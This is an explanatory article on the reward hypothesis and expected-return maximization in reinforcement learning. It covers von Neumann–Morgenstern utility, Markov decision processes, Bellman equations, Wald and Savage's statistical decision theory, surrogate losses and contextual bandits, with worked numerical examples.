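# The reward hypothesis and expected-return maximization in reinforcement learning

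## Expected utility, sequential decisions and the reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A robot learning to walk might get a reward proportional to its forward motion. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The standard aim is to maximize the expected sum of these rewards.

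The idea of making choices by maximizing the expected value of some number is much older than reinforcement learning. Bernoulli proposed it in 1738 to explain why people are cautious in a certain game of chance, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later worked out exactly which preferences it fits (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*). Reinforcement learning uses the same idea, and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that it fits every goal. Researchers call this claim the reward hypothesis. Evaluating it requires some decision theory and a model of sequential decisions.

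### Preferences over lotteries

If someone prefers outcome x to y and y to z, that ranking alone does not determine whether they should take y for certain or toss a coin between x and z, because it does not show how much better x is than y. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore started from a ranking that covers lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, as well as certain outcomes.

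Some notation helps. A ≽ B means that the person likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B; A ≻ B means a strict preference, and A ~ B means indifference. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, in the form that Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give them, are these:

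- *Completeness.* For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence.* For all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- *Continuity.* If A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some p between 0 and 1 for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to be unable to compare them. This is a substantial assumption. Bowling and colleagues give the example of virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers think cannot be ranked against each other. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

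The most important axiom is independence, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with two coins that have the same bias. The first pays an apple on heads, the second pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should then prefer the first coin, whatever the bias. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it landed tails, the choice makes no difference because the prize is chocolate either way, and if it landed heads, the choice is between an apple and a banana. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that a prize is just as good whatever else the person might have won. Someone who enjoys a banana less after narrowly missing an apple will violate the axiom, unless "banana after missing an apple" counts as a separate outcome.

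Continuity requires a break-even point. A traveller who would like to arrive sooner, but would accept no risk of death to do so, violates it. They prefer the slow journey whenever the fast one's probability p of safe arrival is below 1, and the fast one when p = 1, so no value of p makes them indifferent. Few people behave this way, but many describe their preferences this way, and safety requirements are worded similarly.

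Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. First, u ranks lotteries as the person does, so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Second, the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes, so a lottery that gives each outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ has utility Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ).

The usual proof builds this function from indifference. Suppose a person ranks four outcomes from best to worst: a week by the sea, a week in the mountains, a week at home and a week in hospital. We give the sea utility 1 and the hospital utility 0. We then offer the person a choice between the mountains for certain and a lottery with probability p of the sea and 1 − p of the hospital, and adjust p until the two are equally attractive. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and this p is the utility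 of the mountains. For example, the procedure might give 0.95 for the mountains and 0.8 for the week at home.

We can use these numbers to work out the person's preferences between lotteries they haven't been asked about. A fair coin toss between the mountains and home has utility 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.875, so it beats an 85 percent chance of the sea with hospital otherwise. This follows from independence, which lets the person replace the mountains in any lottery with the equally good gamble between sea and hospital, and do the same for home. Every lottery then reduces to a single gamble between sea and hospital, where the chance of the sea is the lottery's expected utility, and the lottery with the higher chance is better.

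The values 1 and 0 for the two ends were arbitrary, and 100 and −40 would have worked as well. If u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Utility is like temperature in that we can choose its origin and scale freely. We can compare differences in utility, so in the example the step from home up to the mountains (0.15) is three times the step from the mountains to the sea (0.05), but it makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as good" as another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a utility function an encoding of a preference relation, which is about right. The theorem doesn't imply that the person calculates anything or that u measures pleasure.

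### Decisions that unfold over time

When an agent acts repeatedly, the consequences of each choice include further choices. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for every step and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

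A two-state MDP, adapted from one in Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), introduces the vocabulary. The states are Left and Right. In Left, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or cross to Right for a reward of −1. In Right, it can only stay, and it receives a reward of +1 at every step. Crossing therefore gives the agent a lower immediate reward than staying in Left, but higher rewards later.

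A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or probabilities of actions, in each state or after each history. A history, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions that actually results. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with each successive reward multiplied by one more factor of γ. An agent that starts in Left and crosses at once collects −1, +1, +1 and so on for ever, and its return is

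−1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −1 + γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 this comes to 8. With γ = 0.5 it is 0, the same as staying in Left forever, and with γ = 0.25 it is about −0.67, so staying is better. The discount factor keeps the infinite sum finite, but it also changes which behaviour is best. In tasks that are sure to end, such as a game of chess, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the undiscounted sum of rewards.

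The value of a policy from a given state is its expected return from there. So far every history was certain, so there was nothing to average over. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at each step in Left, crossing on heads and staying on tails, it may cross at once or only after many steps, and each possibility has its own return. With γ = 0.9 the value V satisfies V = ½ × 8 + ½ × 0.9V, which gives about 7.27. Writing a value in terms of the value one step later in this way gives the Bellman equation. The coin-tossing policy is worse than crossing at once, which is optimal here. Szepesvári recalls that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that needs neither randomness nor memory and is optimal from every starting state.

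A policy and the transition probabilities together give each possible history a probability, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over histories. The return of a history, rather than the reward at a single step, corresponds to the utility of an outcome in vNM's theory. Maximizing expected return is therefore expected-utility maximization with one large restriction on the form of the utility.

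An agent with 10 possible observations and 4 actions has 40 possible steps and about 10¹⁶ possible ten-step histories. The vNM theorem allows any assignment of utilities to those histories, but a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, is specified by just 40 numbers and the discounting.

One apparent way round this, from Bowling and colleagues, is to define the reward for a step as the utility of the history with the step included minus the utility of the history without it. When these rewards are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. The preferences of anyone who satisfies the four axioms can therefore be written as a sum of rewards. This makes the reward hypothesis look trivially true, but only by letting each reward depend on the entire past, which whoever assigns the reward must remember. To get a Markov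 reward, Bowling and colleagues, like Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, have to add an axiom to the original four.

Adding a constant to every reward, unlike adding one to every utility, can also change which policy is best, because the constant adds more to a long history than to a short one. If a robot in a maze gets −1 for each step until it gets out, its best policy is to take the fastest way out. If we add 2 to each of those rewards, the robot earns +1 for every step it spends inside, so its best policy is never to leave. In the Left–Right example, where every history goes on forever, a constant c adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to every return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

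### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's claim covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Any goal, on this view, can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected value of a "cumulative sum", and the thing being summed is a "received scalar signal", the reward.

The claim goes back to a web page that Sutton posted in 2004. Michael Littman, another reinforcement-learning researcher, discussed it in a lecture that the course slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) date to 2017. In 2018 it appeared in the second edition of the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, from which most students now learn it. The textbook's notes attribute the suggestion to Littman, in a personal communication, but most later writers name Sutton alone. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which Littman co-wrote, calls it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis". It is still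 standard teaching, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, presents it in the same words. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it as one of the three dogmas.

Szepesvári distinguishes two readings of the reward hypothesis. The first is advice about research strategy, namely that the field will currently move fastest if it concentrates on problems with a single objective. The second, narrower reading is that a single reward function suffices for any problem one might want an intelligent agent to solve. Szepesvári favours the first. Only the second can be proved or refuted, and only once its terms are defined.

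Bowling and colleagues formalize the hypothesis phrase by phrase. They interpret "goals and purposes" as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. A goal ranks histories independently of the environment, including ones that may turn out to be impossible, and the environment then limits which of them the agent can bring about. Abel, Precup and colleagues had considered, among other things, rankings of the policies themselves. Bowling and colleagues object that if the goal is already a way of behaving, intelligence is needed for little beyond carrying it out. They interpret "well thought of" as a strict equivalence: for any such preferences, there must be a reward and a discount under which one policy ranks at least as high as another exactly when it does under the goal. This standard is demanding, and a designer who only needs the best policy to be ranked first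 could use a weaker one.

Ranking policies by expected return means accepting the vNM axioms, especially independence. Two policies with the same average return count as equally good, even if one delivers that return every time and the other sometimes returns far more and sometimes far less. Anyone who cares about this variability must either find a way to reflect it in the rewards or stop using expected return as the objective.

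The hypothesis goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern by requiring utility to be a "cumulative sum" of the rewards received at each step. If a second visit to the same museum is worth less than the first, a Markov reward can reflect this only when the state records the first visit. The phrase also leaves out discounting, which most of the field's algorithms use. Bowling and colleagues read it broadly, letting the discount factor vary from step to step, so that the reward at step i is multiplied by the product of the discount factors of all earlier steps. They rank one policy at least as high as another if its expected total is at least as high from some point in time onwards. This definition covers plain totals over tasks that end, discounted sums and long-run averages, whereas a narrower one would have made the hypothesis easier to refute but less interesting.

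Sutton uses "scalar" to mean a single number. If the signal had two numbers per step, say one for safety and one for speed, one policy could do better than another on safety but worse on speed, and the signal would not determine which policy was better. A single number makes any two policies comparable, so the hypothesis assumes completeness along with the other axioms. A person who hasn't settled how much speed to trade for safety has to do so before writing down a reward.

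The remaining term, "received", raises the question of where the reward comes from. Bowling and colleagues separate two cases. In one, the preferences belong to the agent, which can work out the reward from what it observes. In the other, they belong to a designer, who supplies the signal from outside. The second case is the usual one in engineering, and in it the signal can differ from what the designer cares about. de Font Reaulx builds a theory of minds on a similar gap. In that theory, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which a mind represents as its target, so making the signal large is different from achieving the goal. Sutton has not treated the supply of rewards as a bottleneck, though an ample supply does not help in choosing the right signal. The forum post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a later paper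 by Sutton and David Silver, who expect "no shortage of grounded signals" once agents have rich contact with the world.

### "Reward is enough"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition Sutton likes. Bowling and colleagues combine this definition with the reward hypothesis and point out that if every goal is a matter of maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence.

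In 2021, Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* that every ability we count as part of intelligence can be explained by how it helps an agent maximize reward in its environment. This claim is related to the reward hypothesis but separate from it. In one of their examples, a squirrel's simple goal of keeping hunger down in a complicated world requires perception to tell good nuts from bad, motor control to handle them, planning to choose where to bury them, memory to recall the places, and social cunning to bluff other squirrels about the locations.

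The older hypothesis is that any goal can be captured by a reward, while the 2021 hypothesis is that maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce intelligence. Either could be true without the other. Perhaps no scalar reward can capture some human purposes, but the squirrel's hunger still explains all of its intelligent behavior. Or a reward might exist for every goal, but no feasible amount of trial and error would turn a reward-maximizer into a capable agent.

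Sutton narrowed the 2021 claim within months, in an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson complained that the paper had nothing on how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton replied that it could not have, because it was about the problem and not about how to solve it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." On this view, a reward specifies what the agent must achieve, and the agent builds models because it needs to achieve it. Earlier in the interview, though, Hanson had summed up the position as the view that an agent trying to maximize reward in some general setting will become generally intelligent, and Sutton called the summary "not unfair". Sutton also said that anything with a general ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If so, part of the thesis is true because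 of how Sutton defines intelligence, and experiments could test the other part, whether learning from reward produces such an ability in practice.

Precup's 2025 lecture *Reward is Enough* amends the slogan with the subtitle "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". It presents the 2021 paper as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could serve as one overarching formulation of the problem. Precup thinks the natural world is rich enough for the hypothesis to hold, and some simulated worlds may be, but most environments in reinforcement-learning research are not. A negative result in a toy world would therefore be weak evidence against the hypothesis, which makes it harder to test. Precup also grants that major recent advances in language came from a different common goal, predicting the next word, but doubts that prediction alone would yield conversation with a purpose.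 Precup calls finding the right reward function surprisingly easy under certain circumstances and sees maximizing the reward efficiently as the real challenge.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) challenged the original slogan for assuming that a single number can express every goal. The amended slogan, with "goals" in place of "reward", no longer depends on that assumption.

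## Choosing between a prediction loss and an expected return

A computer can help look after a factory machine in two ways. It can predict from sensor readings whether the machine has a fault. This is supervised learning, in which the program learns from past readings labelled with the right answer and its score depends on how far its predictions miss. It can also decide each day whether to run the machine or repair it, with a score based on what those decisions earn. This is a reinforcement-learning problem. Both scores are averages over uncertain outcomes, and both draw heavily on an attempt in the 1940s and 1950s to turn statistics into a theory of decision.

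### Wald, Savage and statistics as decision

The mathematician Abraham Wald held that the solution to a statistical problem should tell the statistician what to do. His model of a decision problem has four parts: the available actions, the possible states of the world, a loss for each action in each state, and an experiment whose results depend on the true state (Giocoli, *From Wald to Savage*, 2011). A decision function is any mapping from the experiment's possible results to actions (*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, 2026). Wald judged each decision function by its expected loss, which is its mean loss across the samples that the experiment might have produced. He called this the "risk", though it does not measure variability.

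Suppose a shop must accept or reject a batch of light bulbs. In a good batch 2 percent of the bulbs fail, and in a bad one 30 percent. The loss is 10 for accepting a bad batch and 1 for rejecting a good one. The shop tests ten bulbs and accepts the batch if none fails. A good batch passes with probability 0.98¹⁰, about 0.82, so its expected loss is about 0.18. A bad batch passes with probability 0.7¹⁰, about 0.028, so its expected loss is about 0.28. Rejecting every batch untested gives a loss of 1 if the batch is good and 0 if it is bad. Testing is better for good batches and rejecting is better for bad ones, so the shop needs a way to weigh the two cases against each other.

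One way to choose a rule is to assign prior probabilities to the states and average the expected loss over them. A shop that puts the chance of a bad batch above about 74 percent should then reject without testing. Wald distrusted such priors and tentatively suggested choosing the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here means testing. But he also proved in 1947 that the rules found by averaging over priors form a "complete" class, meaning that for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it does at least as well whatever the true state.

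The person posing a problem has to say how bad each mistake is. According to Giocoli, Wald wrote that choosing these losses was not a matter of mathematics or statistics, and that they could often be measured in money.

The theory also covered decisions that unfold over time. In 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that tests of naval shells went on for thousands of rounds when an experienced officer could see the answer after a few hundred. Wald responded with a test in which the experimenter accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or observes again after every observation, so each action determines whether there will be more data. For the same error rates, this test needs considerably fewer observations on average than a test of fixed length.

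Leonard J. Savage, a younger statistician in the same wartime research group, wanted a fuller account of rational action. In a 1951 review of Wald's last book, he restated the decision problem in terms of acts, states and consequences, and used the choice of whether to carry an umbrella as an example. An act could also be so large that, in a highly idealized sense, a whole life might involve a single decision, to follow a set of maxims that covers all eventualities. In reinforcement learning, such a set of maxims is a policy.

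Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities in a lottery as given. In his 1954 book, Savage assumed only preferences between acts. He proved that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person behaves as if maximizing expected utility, with a single probability distribution over the states and a utility function that is unique up to its origin and scale. An observer could in principle infer both from what the person would choose. Inferring a utility this way is called eliciting it, as in the earlier example of holidays and hospital.

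The second half of Savage's book was supposed to rebuild the standard methods of statistics on the new foundation, but it failed, as Savage later admitted in remarks that Giocoli quotes. Economists instead took up the theorem as their definition of rational choice. The approach was also difficult to use in practice. Wald conceded in 1950 that explicit solutions existed only for a relatively small number of special cases, and *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) reproduces an early assessment that statisticians with specific problems were "likely to be disappointed".

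Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the time, refused to put costs on mistaken scientific conclusions and would not assume that anyone could evaluate them. Savage (1958), in *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, replied that science has goals too, and that mistakes in pursuing them have costs, "however subtle and abstract". He added that in practical problems of estimation the penalty is often nearly proportional to the square of the error. One reason is that if the cost is smooth and is lowest when the estimate is exactly right, it is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small. Squared error can therefore approximate a real cost reasonably well, but only when errors are small and matter equally in both directions.

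### What supervised learning kept and what it dropped

Supervised learning took over Wald's way of stating a problem almost unchanged. Let x be the sensor readings, y the true answer and h the predictor. A loss function ℓ sets a penalty ℓ(h(x), y) for each case, and the aim is to find the predictor with the lowest expected loss,

E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where the average runs over new cases. Nobody knows the distribution of new cases, so the program minimizes the average over n training examples instead:

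(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This is called empirical risk minimization. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) traces it from Bernoulli through von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Wald to Vladimir Vapnik, who made it the general setting of machine learning.

The substitution works if the sample average is close to the expected loss for every predictor under consideration. Suppose the sample average and the expected loss never differ by more than 0.01. The sample can make the chosen predictor look better than it is by at most 0.01, and the best predictor look worse than it is by at most 0.01, so the chosen predictor's expected loss is at most 0.02 above the best available. In 1971, Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the conditions under which this uniform closeness holds for classifiers. The standard argument assumes that training examples and new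 cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

The most obvious loss for a yes-or-no question is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered losses of this kind as a simplification of theoretical interest. They are awkward to minimize because a slight change to the predictor's settings usually alters none of its answers, so the average loss stays the same and can't be used to tell which way to adjust the settings. Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly. According to Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, practitioners choose squared error and log loss largely because these are differentiable.

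Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If a fault occurs, the loss is about 0.11 for a forecast of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. These losses are unrelated to what a fault costs the factory, and no one elicited them from the owner.

They do have a useful property. Suppose the true probability of a fault is q and the predictor reports p. The expected log loss is

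−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. The best report is the true probability. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and squared error has it too. A loss that engineers picked because it was easy to optimize thus asks for exactly what a decision-maker needs to know about the state of the world, and leaves out what the decision-maker wants.

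That omission is the first difference from Savage, whose theorem yields a probability and a utility together. A predictor trained on log loss supplies only the probability. Someone has to add the utility later, and often no one does. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half the papers with yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, the share of right answers. Accuracy is a sensible measure of success only if both kinds of error are equally bad.

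The standard formulation of prediction also leaves out actions. In Wald's theory, someone uses the data to choose an action, such as accepting a batch or firing another shell. The standard formulation ends with the prediction, before anyone acts on it.

Actions also affect the data collected later. If the factory repairs every machine that the predictor flags, next year's records will contain few flagged machines that went on to fail. A predictor trained on those records may learn to treat the warning signs as harmless. The assumption that training data and new cases share a distribution rules out this kind of change in the data. Wald's shell tests, by contrast, were about choosing which data to collect.

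### One decision at a time

If the decision is a single one, all that is missing is a small calculation. Suppose that a missed fault costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of a fault is p, letting the machine run has an expected cost of 10p, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p. The alarm is better when

10p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/11.

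In general, the threshold is the penalty for a false alarm divided by the sum of the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula.

Suppose the factory has 100 machines, each with a 20 percent chance of a fault. If it raises the alarm for all of them, it is wrong about 80 times and pays about 80. If it lets them all run, it is right about 80 percent of the time but pays about 200, two and a half times as much.

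The threshold doesn't depend on which loss trained the predictor. Predicting the true probability minimizes both expected log loss and expected squared error, and factories with different costs can use the same predicted probabilities with different thresholds. This partly answers an objection that Savage attributed to the statistician George Barnard, that scientific inferences from given data are the same for everyone, whereas economic conclusions depend on values and opportunities.

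Flores and colleagues make the connection exact. Suppose that users differ in the ratio between their costs for the two errors, and that each acts on the reported probability with the threshold that suits their own ratio. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally common, the predictor's mean squared error equals the average cost to these users. Log loss is a similar total that gives more weight to extreme thresholds, where one error is far worse than the other. Both surrogate losses are therefore expected costs for a hypothetical population of users, rather than for the factory owner.

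This reasoning requires the reported probabilities to be right, or at least calibrated. Calibration means that about 20 percent of the cases given a probability of 0.2 turn out to have a fault. Suppose a predictor reports 0.05 for a group of machines of which 15 percent are faulty. Under the rule, these machines keep running at an expected cost of 1.5 each, although the expected cost of an alarm would have been only 0.85. A proper loss rewards calibration, but the probabilities can still be wrong if data are limited or the model fits poorly.

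An engineer might prefer to include the costs in training instead, by counting each fault ten times in the loss. The predictor's ideal output is then 10q/(10q + 1 − q), where q is the true probability of a fault. This equals 1/2 when q = 1/11, so the right threshold for this predictor is 1/2. Applying a threshold of 1/11 would count the costs twice and raise the alarm whenever the true probability was above 1/101. The 1/11 threshold therefore works only with losses for which the ideal output is the true probability. The output of a cost-weighted predictor has to be converted back to q first.

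Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared two ways of training networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays. Some networks trained with one disease weighted 99 to 1 in the loss. Others trained without weights, and the researchers applied the 99-to-1 ratio to the finished predictions. For pneumonia, training without weights gave a weighted loss about 7 percent lower, even though the other networks had trained on that loss, and the value of the resulting diagnoses was about 6 percent higher. For two of the other three diseases, the diagnoses were equally good either way. In two image-recognition tests, training without weights cut the weighted loss by 27 and 15 percent but improved the final classifications by less than 1 percent.

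Autor and colleagues attribute this to the heavy weights, which leave little room for learning to reduce the network's loss. With weights of 99 to 1, the ideal output is 0.92 when the true probability is 0.1 and 0.99 when it is 0.5, so telling the two cases apart hardly changes the output or reduces the loss. This ratio is extreme, and the effect might be smaller for a factory with a ratio of 10 to 1. Still, the results favour keeping the probability and the utility separate until making the decision, as Savage's theory does.

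### A decision that changes the next one

The threshold rule assumes that a decision has no lasting consequences, which is usually untrue of decisions about machines. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the MDP in Bellman's classic 1957 study arose from an equipment replacement problem. A small problem of that kind shows what changes when consequences last.

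A machine is either good or worn, and the operator can see which. Running a good machine for a period earns 10, and with probability 0.3 it is worn by the next period. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. Repairing it costs 5, earns nothing that period and makes it good again. The discount factor is 0.9.

Running a worn machine earns 4 now, while repairing it loses 5. An operator who considers only the current period will never repair it. To tell whether this is a mistake, the operator needs the value of each state, which is the highest expected return obtainable from it.

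The return from any state is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. This follows from *additivity*: the return is a discounted sum, so the first term separates from the rest. Now take *expectations*. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected return from the next state onwards is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. In an MDP, what the agent can achieve from a given next state does not depend on how it got there. And because no probability is negative, a better plan for any one next state can never make the whole plan worse. The best plan therefore consists of a first action followed by the best plan from whichever state comes next. In symbols, with V(s) for the value of state s, r(s, a) for the expected reward of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next,

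V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman optimality equation. The earlier coin-tossing example used the version for a fixed policy, and the new element is the maximum over actions.

Improving one branch at a time relies on the independence axiom, with the possible continuations as the branches of a lottery. An agent that maximized the median return, for example, could not in general plan each branch separately. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) report in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, an expected utility of the return has a Bellman equation of its own only if the utility is linear or exponential.

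For the machine, the equation becomes two:

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.7 V(good) + 0.3 V(worn)]

V(worn) = max{ 4 + 0.9 V(worn), −5 + 0.9 V(good) }

The first equation omits repair because repairing a good machine is never worthwhile. If repair is the better choice for a worn machine, then V(worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(good). Substituting this into the first equation gives V(good) = 8.65/0.127, or about 68.1, so V(worn) is about 56.3. Running the worn machine for one more period and then repairing it is worth 4 + 0.9 × 56.3, or about 54.7. This is less than 56.3, which confirms the assumption that repair is better.

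Repairing a worn machine now is only slightly better than repairing it one period later. It lowers the current period's reward by 9, because the operator pays 5 instead of earning 4. But the operator then starts the next period with a good machine instead of a worn one, which adds 11.8 in value, or 10.6 after discounting, for a net gain of 1.6. Never repairing is much worse. A worn machine that runs forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and a good machine under the same policy is worth about 56.2 instead of 68.1.

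### Finding the values by repetition

With two states and two actions, one can guess the policy and solve the equations. For larger problems, value iteration removes the need to guess. It starts from any values, such as 0 for both states, puts them into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and uses the results as the new values. In the table, the two middle columns show the value of each action when the machine is worn, and the larger becomes the new value of that state.

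| Round | Good | Worn, if run | Worn, if repaired | Better when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 | run |
| 2 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 4.0 | run |
| 3 | 23.0 | 10.8 | 10.6 | run |
| 4 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 15.7 | repair |
| 5 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 19.7 | repair |
| 10 | 46.5 | 33.1 | 34.7 | repair |
| 50 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 56.0 | repair |

After three rounds, the intermediate values are the best expected returns for an operator who will scrap the machine in three periods. This operator should not repair it, because three periods are too few to recover the cost of the repair. With four periods left, repair is worthwhile. The policy is correct from the fourth round on, long before the values are accurate.

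The values converge because each round shrinks the error. If two sets of values differ by at most d in every state, then for any action their averages over next states also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this to at most 0.9d. Taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge the gap, because if the two values of every action differ by at most 0.9d, so do the two maximums. An update leaves the true values unchanged, so the largest error in any other set falls by at least a tenth in every round. It starts at 68.1 and is about 0.3 after 50 rounds. The same argument shows that the equation has only one solution, because an update would bring two different solutions closer together, but it must leave both unchanged.

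Value iteration requires the rewards and transition probabilities. When they are unknown, the program has to learn from experience. It can learn them by prediction, for example by estimating the 0.3 from maintenance records, and then plan with the Bellman equation. Supervised learning may be part of the solution even when expected return is the objective. But the records depend on past decisions. If the operator has always repaired worn machines at once, the records contain no data on what running a worn machine earns, and the program can find out only by running one.

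Values also determine how much each mistake counts in a threshold rule. Suppose the sensor fails for one period and then works again, so that for that period the operator has only a predictor's probability p that the machine is worn. Repairing a good machine loses 68.1 − 56.3 = 11.8 in value, and running a worn one loses 56.3 − 54.7 = 1.6. By the earlier formula, the operator should repair when p exceeds 11.8/(11.8 + 1.6), or about 0.88. This is a one-shot decision that needs only a well-calibrated predictor, but the two losses include everything that happens later, so the operator could not know them without first solving the sequential problem.

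Supervised learning could also produce the right policy directly if an expert labelled each state with the best action and the program learned to imitate the labels. The expert would already have solved the sequential problem, by calculation or long practice. The program can learn this solution by minimizing a prediction loss, but that does not involve weighing the cost of a repair today against income tomorrow.

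### Contextual bandits

The contextual bandit lies between these two kinds of problem. In each round the program observes some information, called the context, then chooses an action and receives a reward. The action does not affect the next context. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the contextual bandit as a single-step MDP in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, and *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) lists recommendations, online advertising, clinical trials and pricing as applications.

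A bandit problem, like supervised learning, treats each case separately. The best policy picks the action with the highest expected reward in each context, with no future value to calculate. But the program receives only the reward of the action it took. A program that predicts faults later learns the right answer and can calculate the loss for any other prediction, whereas a program that chooses an advertisement never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. It must sometimes try actions that look inferior to find out how good they are, so its actions affect what it learns even though they don't affect which visitor arrives next.

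Whether a problem is a bandit or a full MDP depends on whether actions affect future states, and designers can misjudge this. Gazi and colleagues discuss a phone app that uses someone's heart rate or reported stress to decide whether to send a health notification. If each message affects only the next hour, this is a bandit problem. But they also warn that badly delivered messages can lead people to remove the app, in which case today's message affects whether the app can help them tomorrow. In the machine example, a bandit program would compare immediate rewards of 4 and −5 and run the worn machine forever. It would lose about 17 percent of the obtainable value when starting with a good machine and 29 percent when starting with a worn one. More data would not help, because the program would already be estimating the immediate rewards correctly but maximizing them instead of the expected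 return.

### Expected utility as a norm

Reinforcement learning arguably preserves more of Savage's idea of rational choice than supervised learning does. Murphy's textbook-length *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2025) introduces the reinforcement learning objective under the heading "Maximum expected utility principle". This objective scores a policy by the consequences of following it, so nobody has to supply the right answer in each state.

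The sizes of the rewards also matter in a way that the sizes of a prediction loss often do not. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, an engineer can replace log loss with squared error and get the same probabilities, but changing a reward can change which policy is best. In the machine example, repair is best as long as it costs less than about 10.6, so a designer who enters a repair cost of 12 instead of 5 gets an agent that never repairs anything. A designer who writes down a reward commits to such trade-offs, much as a person does when answering von Neumann and Morgenstern's questions about gambles.

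But a designer can make that commitment without noticing it. The rewards in the factory are sums of money that somebody gains or loses, while elsewhere they may be whatever is easy to measure. Gazi and colleagues' example of a reward is the value of a biomarker, a bodily measurement that may stand in for the patient's health. Pitis observes that the reasons for using the discounted sum have historically been practical, such as that it permits precise theoretical statements, and that no one had established that it was suitable as a general model of human preferences. A convenient reward is open to the same complaint as a convenient loss. It may do more harm, because a threshold can correct for consequences that a probability leaves out, whereas a trained policy already has the trade-offs built in.

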